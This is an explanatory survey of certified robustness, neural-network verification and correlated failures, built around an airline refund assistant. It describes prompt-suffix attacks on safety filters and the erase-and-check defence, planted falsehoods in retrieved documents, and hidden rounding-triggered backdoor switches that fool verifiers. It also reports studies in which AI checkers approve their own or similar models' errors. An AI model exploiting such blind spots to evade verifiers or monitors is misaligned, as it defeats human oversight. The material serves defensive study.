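*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) reports the best ImageNet results in the table below. A second model removes most of the noise from each copy before the classifier receives it, and the researchers trained the classifier on cases where this cleaning goes badly wrong.

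*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids random sampling by using a network whose scores can change by no more than the distance between two inputs. The certified radius is then the gap between the two highest scores, divided by √2. Computing it takes one run of the model and introduces no sampling error, but the certificate still relies on the software being correct and on rounding errors being too small to matter. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses a different distance, which lets every number in the photo change by up to a fixed amount. CIFAR-10 is a collection of tiny photos in ten categories.

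| Photos | Certified change | Source | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Distance 0.5 | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% | 67% |
| ImageNet | Distance 0.5 | Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 79% |
| ImageNet | Distance 1.0 | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 37% | 57% |
| ImageNet | Distance 1.0 | Hedayatnia and colleagues | 64% | 79% |
| ImageNet | Distance 1.0, no sampling | Hu and colleagues | 22% | 41% |
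| ImageNet | Distance 3.0 | Hedayatnia and colleagues | 29% | 68% |
| CIFAR-10 | Distance 0.14, no sampling | Hu and colleagues | 82% | 93% |
| CIFAR-10 | Distance 1.0 | Hedayatnia and colleagues | 47% | 75% |
| CIFAR-10 | Every number by 2/255 | *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* | 65% | 79% |

Certified accuracy on ImageNet has risen a lot since 2019. However, Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 ImageNet photos, so their 64% is compatible with a true figure between 54% and 73%. Smoothing also lowers accuracy on unaltered photos. According to *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), a classifier often used in this research gets 88.6% of ImageNet right without smoothing, but none of the ImageNet models in the table exceeds 79%.

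More noise gives larger radii but makes photos harder to recognise. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports tests in which a model with σ = 0.25 classified 87% of CIFAR-10 photos correctly but could certify none at a distance of 1.0. With σ = 1.0, the same model classified 48% correctly and certified 19% at that distance. The paper's method uses one smoothed model to choose the noise level for each photo and a second to classify it. The answer is stable only where both models are, so the certified radius is the smaller of the two models' radii, and their chances of a false certificate are added together.

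Certificates from smoothing also take a lot of computing time. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time to certify ImageNet's 50,000 validation photos, with 100,000 copies of each, at over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, or nearly two minutes per photo.

Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce the certification step to a single run by weakening the guarantee. They use a quick test to approve answers and set its threshold with a method related to conformal prediction. They guarantee that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs will be approved even though an alteration has changed their answer. The test approved 56% of the ImageNet photos, compared with 70% for full smoothing. Because the 5% limit applies to all photos, it would allow up to 9% of the approvals to be false, although the measured error rate was 2.3% of all photos. As in conformal prediction, the guarantee holds only on average, so an individual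 approval may be false.

### Certificates for text

Software can't add a little noise to a word as it can to a pixel's brightness, so researchers have to define the permitted changes to text in another way. One option is to list acceptable synonyms for each word. If a message has 20 words and each has five synonyms, the certificate has to cover 6^20 versions, or more than three thousand trillion. Software can't try them all, but it can replace words at random, take a majority vote of the model's outputs over many versions, and derive a bound much as randomized smoothing does. The certificate covers only the listed synonyms, and somebody has to check that they mean the same thing.

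A certificate can also cover a number of edits. Brau and colleagues describe a method that certifies this number in one run by limiting how much each insertion, deletion or replacement can change a model's scores. A certificate for one edit would guarantee that a single typo can't change a decision, as one did with a model like Jev. But the limit is hard to impose on attention, the mechanism language models use to relate tokens to one another. Brau and colleagues know of no model with attention that has certificates as large as those of older designs for images.

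### Erase-and-check

Some altered messages are much longer than the original, so a certificate that covers only a few edits doesn't apply to them. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents a certificate for added text up to a set length. Its procedure, erase-and-check, works with any filter that labels messages harmful or safe, including a learned one.

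The simplest version covers text added at the end. The filter checks the whole message, then the message without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to a limit of, say, 20 tokens. If it labels any of these 21 versions harmful, the procedure blocks the message.

Suppose the filter labels a message harmful, and someone adds up to 20 tokens to the end. One of the 21 versions is then the original message, so the procedure blocks the longer message too, regardless of what the added text contains or how someone found it.

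But this argument applies only if the filter labels the original message harmful, and only a test can show how often it does so. Kumar and colleagues tried two filters on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. One, based on the language model Llama 2, detected 92%, and the other, a smaller model called DistilBERT, detected 100%. The procedure is therefore certain to detect at least the same shares of these requests after any addition within the limit. Kumar and colleagues call these figures certified accuracy, and they obtained them without testing any altered requests.

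The theorem extends the 92% from the original requests to the altered ones, but the 92% itself is an ordinary test result for one collection. Kumar and colleagues ran the Llama 2 filter on 60,000 random draws from these requests, which made the figure accurate to within one percentage point at 99.9% confidence. The repeated draws account for the randomness in Llama 2's replies, but they don't show that other people's harmful requests resemble those in AdvBench. They also trained the DistilBERT filter on examples from AdvBench, so a buyer shouldn't expect it to detect 100% of harmful requests from elsewhere. The certificate also offers no protection against someone who starts with a request the filter misses.

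Each additional version gives the filter another chance to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts, independently each time, 21 checks would block 19% of them. The measured rate was much lower, probably because the versions are so similar. With a limit of 20 tokens, the procedure blocked 3% of safe requests with Llama 2 and 2% with DistilBERT.

The number of versions the filter has to check rises steeply if the added text can be anywhere in the message. For a message of 100 tokens with one inserted block of up to 20, it has to check about 1,800 versions. If the added tokens can be scattered through the message, it has to check about 167,000 even when the limit is three added tokens. Kumar and colleagues also offer faster procedures that check only some versions, but these have no guarantee.

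The airline could use erase-and-check to block abusive messages, since adding a paragraph of nonsense after a threat doesn't make it less abusive. It would work badly for deciding refunds, because an added sentence can change what a customer is owed. She may write that her flight left nine hours late, then add that she did not travel. The airline doesn't want a decision that ignores that last sentence.

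### Corrupted documents in retrieval

A language model that answers from retrieved documents can repeat a falsehood that someone has planted in one of them. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a system that limits the influence of each document. It divides the retrieved passages into separate groups, has the model answer from each group alone, and combines the answers.

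A vote shows why this can give a guarantee. Suppose the system retrieves ten passages and uses each one separately to answer whether a refund is due, getting eight yeses and two noes. Corrupting one passage can change only one vote. Corrupting two could reduce the result to six against four, which would leave the answer the same, but corrupting three could produce a tie. The certificate for this question therefore covers two corrupted passages, whatever they contain.

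RobustRAG has to combine whole texts, which is harder than counting votes. It does this by comparing keywords or by combining the model's predictions as it writes. For some questions in their tests, Xiang and colleagues could certify a minimum quality of response even against an attacker who knows the defence in full. For the others, they could give no useful guarantee. Separating the passages also makes it harder to answer questions that require two of them together, such as when a refund rule is on one page and its exception is on another.

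The airline has to justify its assumption about how many passages are corrupt. In the standard test of *PRA-RAG* (2026), a newer method that combines answers from groups of three passages, the system retrieves eight passages, of which one is corrupt (20%, rounded down). But an outsider who can publish one false page can often publish five. The assumption is much easier to defend for the airline's own policy library, where only a few employees can add documents. Even there, the certificate covers only tampering, and an outdated page that the airline forgot to remove can win the vote.

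### Distance and meaning

The certified distance is often a poor measure of the changes that matter. Cullen and colleagues note that the usual distances are unlikely to cover rotating or shifting an image. If a customer's scan of a boarding pass shifts one pixel to the left, a person will see no difference, but every pixel along the edge of a letter may flip between black and white. A thousand flipped pixels make a distance of about 55, far beyond a radius of 1.9.

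A certificate can also cover changes that should alter the model's answer. In a small scan, the decimal point in "$1.50" may be a single dark pixel. Removing it is a change of at most 1.7, so a model with a certified radius of 1.9 has to read the same amount with and without the point. In a letter, deleting the word "not" from "I did not travel" is one edit, and it reverses the meaning. If the two versions of the letter have different right answers, a certificate for one edit would guarantee that the model gets at least one of them wrong.

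Cullen and colleagues conclude that today's certificates may provide more "security theater" than security, especially when buyers take the word "guaranteed" to cover every attack. But they accept that the certified distance is a reliable proxy for how easily people could detect an alteration and how much it would cost the attacker. Defenders of certificates also argue that a test covers only the alterations somebody thought of, and that researchers have repeatedly broken defences that passed such tests. A certificate can't fail in this way within its stated set of alterations. Brau and colleagues add that the mathematics doesn't depend on pixels, so engineers who find a better measure of distance can use it instead.

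This reply is convincing when somebody has to hide a change to an existing original, but it is weaker for most of what the airline receives. Kumar and colleagues observe that a person who wants to mislead a language model does not need to hide the change, because nobody compares the message with an earlier version. A customer with a false claim writes the entire letter, so there is no honest original to measure a distance from. Certificates are more useful to the airline against blurred scans, typing errors and tampering with its own documents.

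### What the airline may promise

For the document sorter, the airline could promise:

"For at least 60% of a random sample of last month's photos, our system gave the right document type and a certificate that no change of distance 0.5 or less alters the winning answer. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The system may abstain on an altered photo."

The 60% should be a lower confidence bound, measured on customers' documents, and the certificates have to be recomputed for each new model. Readers who don't know what a distance of 0.5 means can be told that it is less than turning one pixel from black to white.

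For a filter with erase-and-check, suppose staff collect a random sample of 1,000 abusive messages and the filter detects 940. The airline could then write:

"We are 95% confident that our filter detects at least 92% of abusive messages like those we received last month. If it detects a message, it will still block that message when up to 20 tokens are added to the end. This guarantee does not cover rewording or text added anywhere else."

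## Formal verification of neural networks: proof for every input in a set

A robustness certificate covers small changes to a single input. Formal verification can cover a much larger set, such as every claim with a fare up to $5,000 and a delay up to 72 hours, and it can prove properties other than that the answer stays the same. It analyzes the calculations inside the model instead of tallying the model's answers on noisy copies of an input, so sampling error can't make the result wrong.

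Suppose the airline trains a small neural network to suggest compensation from five numbers, including the fare and the length of the delay. A neural network passes its input through layers of weighted sums and simple functions, and language models are very large examples. The airline wants to guarantee that the suggestion never exceeds $600, and that a longer delay never lowers it if the other four numbers stay the same. A line of code can enforce the first guarantee by reducing any higher amount to $600. The second involves comparing a claim with others that nobody has made, so code that sees one claim at a time can't enforce it, but a proof about the network can establish it.

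### Bounds for a network with two units

The following network is small enough to verify by hand. Both inputs, x1 and x2, lie between 0 and 1, and the output is

y = max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x2)

The ReLU function, max(0, z), keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. Many networks consist almost entirely of weighted sums and ReLUs. We want to know how large the output y can get.

Interval arithmetic tracks only the range of each value. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU gives at most 1. The second also gives at most 1, so y ≤ 2.

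This bound is true but loose, meaning it is higher than any value y reaches. The first term equals 1 only if x2 is 0, and the second only if x2 is 1. Interval arithmetic does not account for both terms containing the same x2.

A tighter method replaces each ReLU with a straight line that is never below it. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the formula for this line. For z between −1 and 1 it is (z + 1)/2. The second ReLU has no effect here because x2 is never negative, so

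y ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + x2 = (x1 + x2 + 1)/2 ≤ 1.5

Splitting into cases gives the exact answer. If x1 is at least x2, then y = x1 − x2 + x2 = x1, which is at most 1. If x1 is smaller than x2, the first term is 0 and y = x2, which is also at most 1. So y never exceeds 1, and it reaches 1 when x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.

A verifier is a program that carries out such reasoning. It is sound if every property it reports as proved holds, and complete if it can also prove every property that holds. Interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete. It cannot prove y ≤ 1.2, although the property is true, so it returns "unknown". Case splitting is both sound and complete, but it can take far too long. Each ReLU is either positive or zero, so a network with n ReLUs can have up to 2^n cases, which is about 2 × 10^90 for n = 300.

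Modern verifiers therefore combine the two ideas in a procedure called branch and bound. They compute bounds first and split a case in two only if the bounds are too loose to settle it. They then compute new bounds for each half, where many ReLUs can no longer change sign and need no further splitting. This often works well, but *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that the general problem is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that is fast for every ReLU network, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

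Bounds also tend to get looser as networks get deeper, because each layer starts from the previous layer's overestimates. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used interval arithmetic for some intermediate values and compared the final bounds with those they got by using straight-line bounds throughout. The results differed by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and by up to 792 in a six-layer network, which is enough to make the six-layer bounds useless for most purposes.

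### Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft

The best-known application of these methods is to ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of over two gigabytes, a lot for an aircraft's certified computers. A prototype replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together need less than three megabytes.

Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes as input the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. The time until the aircraft reach the same altitude band and the previous advice determine which network to use. The network scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn left or right. The system gives the one with the lowest score. Engineers had tested an earlier version of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can still give wrong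 advice for inputs between the tested ones.

Katz and colleagues wrote a verifier called Reluplex and used it to check ten properties.

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 |
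| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each version | Proved for all |
| If it is near and approaching from the left, the advice is a strong right turn | 1 | Proved |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| If the vertical separation is large and the previous advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted |
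| Three further properties | 1 each | Proved |

Proving the first property for 41 networks took more than four days of computing. But Reluplex needed far fewer than 2^300 cases, because after splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs, it often didn't need to split on the rest.

For the refuted property about a large vertical separation, Reluplex found an input on which the network's output differed from the original table. The developers planned to fix this error by retraining. The 35 refutations of the other property came from a fault in the specification. The networks have a strong tendency to repeat their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away. This behaviour was acceptable, but the people who wrote the property had not allowed for it.

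None of the ten properties guarantees that the aircraft will not collide. Proving that would also require a model of how both aircraft move after the advice. Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with earlier work that looked for collision-free regions using the table. They also state that Reluplex rounds its calculations and does not guarantee soundness, so "proved" here means proved if no rounding error affected the verifier.

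### What verifiers could do in 2026

Verifiers have improved much since then. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a contest in which 13 tools worked on the same problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The ACAS Xu set now has 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools solved all of them, including the five that Reluplex had left unanswered, often within a few seconds.

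The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the contest, proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. The table shows its results on some of the problem sets.

| Network | Parameters (learned numbers) | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Sentence filter (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| Vision transformers for tiny photos | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 62% |
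| Classifiers for tiny photos in 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| VGG-16, a classifier for ordinary photos | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its verification problems allow changes to only one pixel. The vision transformers are tiny, but they use attention, as language models do, and attention is harder to bound than a ReLU.

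Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one wrong result or failed to supply a working counterexample. A last-minute bug spoiled 955 of one tool's results, while α,β-CROWN had a single error. The organisers often don't know the right answer, so they accept "proved" unless another tool finds a counterexample, which makes some scores hard to interpret. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported all 200 properties as proved, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT's result could be a real advance, but the people who compiled these problems had removed nearly all the false properties, so a program that always answered "proved" would have scored about as well.

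Some tools in the contest don't aim for soundness on every problem. SobolBox searches for the highest and lowest outputs it can find and reports "proved" if none of them breaks the property. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound". The contest credited it with 204 such results. A buyer who receives a "verified" network should ask which method produced the verdict and whether it also produced a proof that a second program can check. Ladner and colleagues hope to require such proofs in future contests.

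### The distance to a language model

Some published language models have a trillion parameters or more, over 7,000 times as many as VGG-16, and memory is one obstacle to verifying them. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that verifiers usually have to fit a network's weights and the coefficients of their bounds on a single graphics processor. They divided the weights between two processors, which reduced peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks without changing the bounds. That helps with networks somewhat too big for one processor, but a trillion parameters would require a far larger reduction.

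The set of inputs is a bigger obstacle. The five ACAS Xu inputs are numbers with ranges, so a few inequalities describe every encounter. Text has no such ranges, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 ten-token messages. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a sound verifier that only sends inputs to the model and reads its outputs would have to try essentially all of them in the worst case. Proof is practical only for sets with a structure the verifier can use, such as all messages that follow a fixed template.

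The largest language model checked from end to end appears to be GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) say that they know of no earlier result at this size. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, and the researchers let all these numbers vary by at most 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other token. The resulting set of inputs contains infinitely many lists of numbers, but the original text is the only real text in it.

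Much of what they proved also concerns the model's internals, such as which earlier word a part of the model gives the most weight, and does not establish that an answer is true or harmless. For the deeper layers, they estimated one error term from samples and doubled it as a safety margin, so the results for those layers are not complete proofs. A search for counterexamples in 450 cases found none. On the next larger GPT-2, with 355 million parameters, a single case took about 45 minutes.

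### Properties that nobody can write as a formula

Verifying a property requires first writing it as a condition on inputs and outputs, which is easy for the compensation network. If two claims differ only in the delay, the network must suggest at least as much compensation for the one with the longer delay. The contest included properties of this type, and four tools refuted all 50 in one set for collision-avoidance networks. The airline will therefore probably have to train its network specifically for the property before a proof succeeds.

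Nobody can write "harmless" or "not misleading" as a condition on a sequence of tokens. A developer could train a second network to score harmfulness and prove that the score always stays below a limit, but the proof would cover only the scores, which may be wrong. One problem set in the contest has this structure. One network generates pictures of a car at a requested distance, and another estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier proves that the estimate is close to the request, and this proof can succeed even if the estimate is wrong.

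### From a letter or a sensor to the verified input

A proof about a network doesn't establish that the network's input is correct. If a sensor reports a distance of three kilometres when the true distance is one, the ACAS Xu network can satisfy every proved property and still give the wrong advice. Similarly, if a language model reads the length of the delay from the customer's letter, the compensation network can receive a wrong input, as the denied-boarding rule can.

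safeNLP, the contest's sentence filter, shows how wide this gap is for text. It recognises, for example, when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, so that a chatbot can answer truthfully. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network classifies them. To define the set for one sentence, the researchers generated variations with the same meaning, turned those into numbers too, and took the smallest box that contained them all. The verifier had to prove that the network gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

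α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 problems, proving 418 and refuting 662. A proof covers every point in a box, but a new way of asking the question may fall outside it. A refutation can also be misleading, since the failing point may not correspond to any sentence a person could write. The language model that produces the 30 numbers lies outside the proof altogether.

The same problem arises with camera images. One set of test problems in the contest covers photos from a moving camera, but the permitted movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another covers a network that steers an aircraft on the taxiway using camera images. The researchers attached an image generator to the front of this network, which produces the whole scene from four numbers. A proof can then cover realistic changes to the scene, but only for images that the generator can produce.

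### Rounding in the deployed network

Most proofs assume that the network computes with exact numbers, but the deployed network rounds its results. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a verifier that is sound for exact arithmetic can therefore be wrong about the deployed network.

They hid a switch inside a network that recognises handwritten digits. It calculates

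2^24 + 1 − 2^24

The exact value of (2^24 + 1) − 2^24 is 1, but 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds 2^24 + 1 to 2^24 and gets 0. The 0 activates a switch in the network, which then gives wrong answers. The network's accuracy was 98.11% with 64-bit numbers and 0.11% with 32-bit numbers. Szász and colleagues tried ten combinations of verifier and settings, and each missed a switch of this kind.

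Other switches respond to the order in which numbers are added, which can depend on batch size, as it did for the answers about Feynman. On one graphics processor, a network was 0.11% accurate when it received images one at a time and 98.11% accurate when it received them in batches of ten. All ten verifiers detected that switch, but six missed a subtler one that also worked on a real system.

Somebody has to plant such a switch, so the risk is greatest when the network comes from a supplier the airline doesn't trust. In a network the airline trained itself, rounding will normally change the output only slightly, and a proof with some margin should still hold. To make the verifier's calculations match the network's exactly, Szász and colleagues suggest fixing the hardware and software so that the network always calculates in the same order, and having the verifier follow that order and its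 rounding. They know of no verifier that is sound when the order can vary.

Rounding also affects refutations. Earlier rounds of the contest accepted counterexamples that broke a property only if a small tolerance was allowed, so "proved" and "refuted" could both count as correct answers to the same problem. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if it breaks the property with no tolerance.

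### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

The ACAS Xu proofs cover only the advice, because they include no model of what the aircraft do next. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes adding such a model for AI systems in general. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it fails to. Above certain levels of risk or capability, developers would have to provide this evidence themselves, as the makers of other safety-critical systems do. In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop tools for this approach.

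The most detailed objections concern the world model. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. He adds that even with complete rules, data about the starting conditions would seldom be accurate enough to prove anything strong about the real world. According to Dickson, engineers have known about these limits for decades, and leading supporters of verification have mostly dismissed them.

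In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker argues that some proposals would require predictions about the human body that are "a thousand years of progress in microbiology" away, since the function of much human RNA is still unknown. The speaker supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other safety work. A company that built only verified software and gave up generally capable AI would lose to its competitors.

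Steve Omohundro, a supporter of provably safe AI, replied to Dickson's article in the LessWrong comments, agreeing with most of its specific points and accepting that the slow adoption of formal methods is some evidence of serious difficulties. But he expects much more powerful adversaries within a decade, along with AI systems that are much better at mathematics, and concludes that past experience is a poor guide.

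Another reply is to replace the large network with code that can be verified. *Provably Safe AI*, also a FAR.AI talk, describes a tool that examines a trained network, works out which algorithm it has learned and writes it as ordinary Python code. In the example, researchers took the code extracted from a network that had learned to add numbers, translated it into Dafny, a language for verified programs, and proved that it adds all numbers correctly, including those that never appeared in training. The result is a fixed rule that a learned model helped to discover. The speaker calls this a toy example, and nobody has extracted a language model's ability to answer letters in this way. The speaker also argues that the law should forbid artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, as it forbids selling drugs without them.

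Dickson's objection is strongest where the outcome depends on people or living things. A proof needs limits that reality stays within, not complete rules of physics. For two aircraft, engineers know many of these limits, such as the tightest turn each can make. Such limits give a loose but sound world model, much like the bounds from interval arithmetic. Nobody knows comparable limits on what a person might do after reading an AI system's answer. The proposal therefore looks much more promising for a flight controller or a power grid than for a general-purpose chatbot.

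### When AI writes the proof

Omohundro's expectation about mathematics has partly come true. AI systems now write long proofs that Lean can check, so nobody has to trust the system that wrote them. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) describes the general arrangement, in which an unreliable AI system can produce the work as long as a sound checker accepts only work that meets an approved specification. The AI system's error rate then doesn't affect the guarantee.

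AI has also reduced the work needed to build verifiers. Over two months, two people at Stony Brook University had Anthropic's Claude Code write vibecheck, the tool that came second in the 2026 contest. It solved 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers recorded no wrong results. The problems it solved included all 100 in a set with known answers. But vibecheck did not make much larger networks verifiable. A better program can avoid many of the 2^n cases, but for some networks there may be no short proof.

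Making proofs easier to write helps the airline most with ordinary code. An AI system could write a proof that every route to the payment service passes through the $50 rule, which would once have taken a specialist months, and Lean or a similar program would check it. Somebody at the airline would still have to decide whether the limit should apply per order, per ticket or per customer, though an AI system might raise the question.

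## Combining components without assuming they fail separately

The airline can now make promises about several parts of its refund assistant. To make one about the whole assistant, which is what customers use, it has to know how often the parts fail on the same request. Vendors often just multiply the parts' failure rates. That is correct only if the failures are independent, meaning that one part's failure doesn't change the probability that another fails.

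### Layers and steps

Two layers of protection let a bad case through only when both miss it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the rate at which this happens:

joint failure = p1 × p2 + ρ × √(p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2))

Here p1 and p2 are the two failure rates, and ρ is the correlation between the failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. If both rates are 1% and ρ is 0.3, the joint failure rate is 0.01% + 0.30%, or about 0.31%. At 10,000 requests a day, that is about 31 joint failures a day, compared with one if the failures were independent.

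Layers can be this strongly correlated without sharing a fault. Suppose 3% of customers' letters are hard to understand, and each layer misreads a third of those and none of the rest. Each layer then fails on 1% of letters. Even if the layers' errors on the hard letters are independent, both will misread a ninth of them, which is 0.33% of all letters.

If the airline doesn't know the correlation, it can rely only on the Fréchet bounds, which hold for any kind of dependence:

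max(0, p1 + p2 − 1) ≤ joint failure ≤ the smaller of p1 and p2

If two layers each fail 1% of the time, they can both fail together anywhere from 0 to 1% of the time. The airline therefore can't guarantee a lower failure rate for the pair than for the better layer alone.

When several steps must all succeed, the chance that at least one fails is no more than the sum of their failure rates, whether or not the failures are independent. If ten steps each succeed 99% of the time, the whole sequence fails at most 10% of the time. Assuming independence makes little difference here, but it changes the answer a hundredfold for layers that back each other up.

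| Arrangement | Failure rate if independent | Highest possible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers at 1%, both must fail | 0.01% | 1% |
| Ten steps at 1%, one failure is enough | 9.6% | 10% |

Adding checkers can block more good answers. If either of two checkers can block an answer, two that each block 3% of good answers can together block up to 6%.

The chances of a misleading test add up too. If the airline has a 95% upper confidence bound for each of ten steps, the chance that at least one bound is too low could be as high as 50%. To be 95% confident in the total, it needs 99.5% confidence for each step. If no case fails, that takes about 5.3/p cases per step instead of 3/p, where p is the failure rate the airline wants to rule out.

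### Five errors predicted, twenty released

Suppose the assistant's language model answers 1% of requests wrongly, or 100 a day, and the vendor of the learned checker advertises that it misses 5% of wrong answers. Multiplying the two gives 5 wrong answers released each day. The correct formula looks almost the same:

released errors = wrong answers × share of those wrong answers that the checker approves

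This formula is exact and doesn't assume independence. But the share of wrong answers that the checker misses has to be measured on this language model's errors, and the vendor probably measured its 5% on a different collection. If the checker misses 20% of this model's errors, it releases 20 wrong answers a day. That fits the end-to-end test, in which employees found 6 wrong answers among 3,000 released ones. If the true number were 5 a day, fewer than one such test in 200 would turn up 6 or more.

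The jump from 5% to 20% is invented, but there is evidence for jumps of this size. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small models answer questions about medical images and then judge wrong answers from all six, without knowing which model had written them. Every model approved its own errors more readily than the others' errors. After adjusting for how permissive each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were, the researchers found that the odds of approval (the share approved divided by the share rejected) were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher for a model's own errors. At those ratios, a checker that misses 5% of other models' errors would miss 11% to 31% of its own. The six models approved 71% of their own wrong answers on average, so the ratios may differ for better checkers.

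### Programs written separately

Software engineers encountered this problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority answer is used. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

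Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They were told not to discuss it with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more. Six programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 expected if the programs had failed independently, given their individual failure rates. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

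Four students made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, and found no fault in the specification. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works, and cautioned that their result concerns one problem and programs of at most 1,004 lines.

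In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Forty-eight programs passed the 200 tests. In the next million tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Using a different programming language often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same tests. Many of the agents computed the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

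Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million tests from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, more than half of the single programs' failures came from one very bad program, which any two better ones can outvote. Of all the possible groups of three, 68% never failed, and the others failed about 416 times each on average. These failures remained because voting can't remove a mistake that two of the three programs share.

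Results on a wider range of tasks are similar. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models write programs for 224 problems. Combining five programs by majority vote raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the versions, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

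### Language models that make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A model checking another model's answer marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. In the paper's tests, models acting as judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves.

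*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that judges also favour models whose mistakes resemble their own, even after adjusting for those models' actual accuracy. One Qwen judge scored a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Qwen model got 41% and the Llama model 51%. The paper also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

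Buying the checker from a different company may do little to prevent joint failures. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge the same true and false claims, using a small trained classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal numbers. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that share was slightly higher for mixed pairs. The formula for joint failure adds two terms. The models' accuracy affects both, while the correlation affects only one, which made up about half of the total in these tests. So the airline should probably choose the checker that makes the fewest errors on the airline's own cases, even if a less related one is available.

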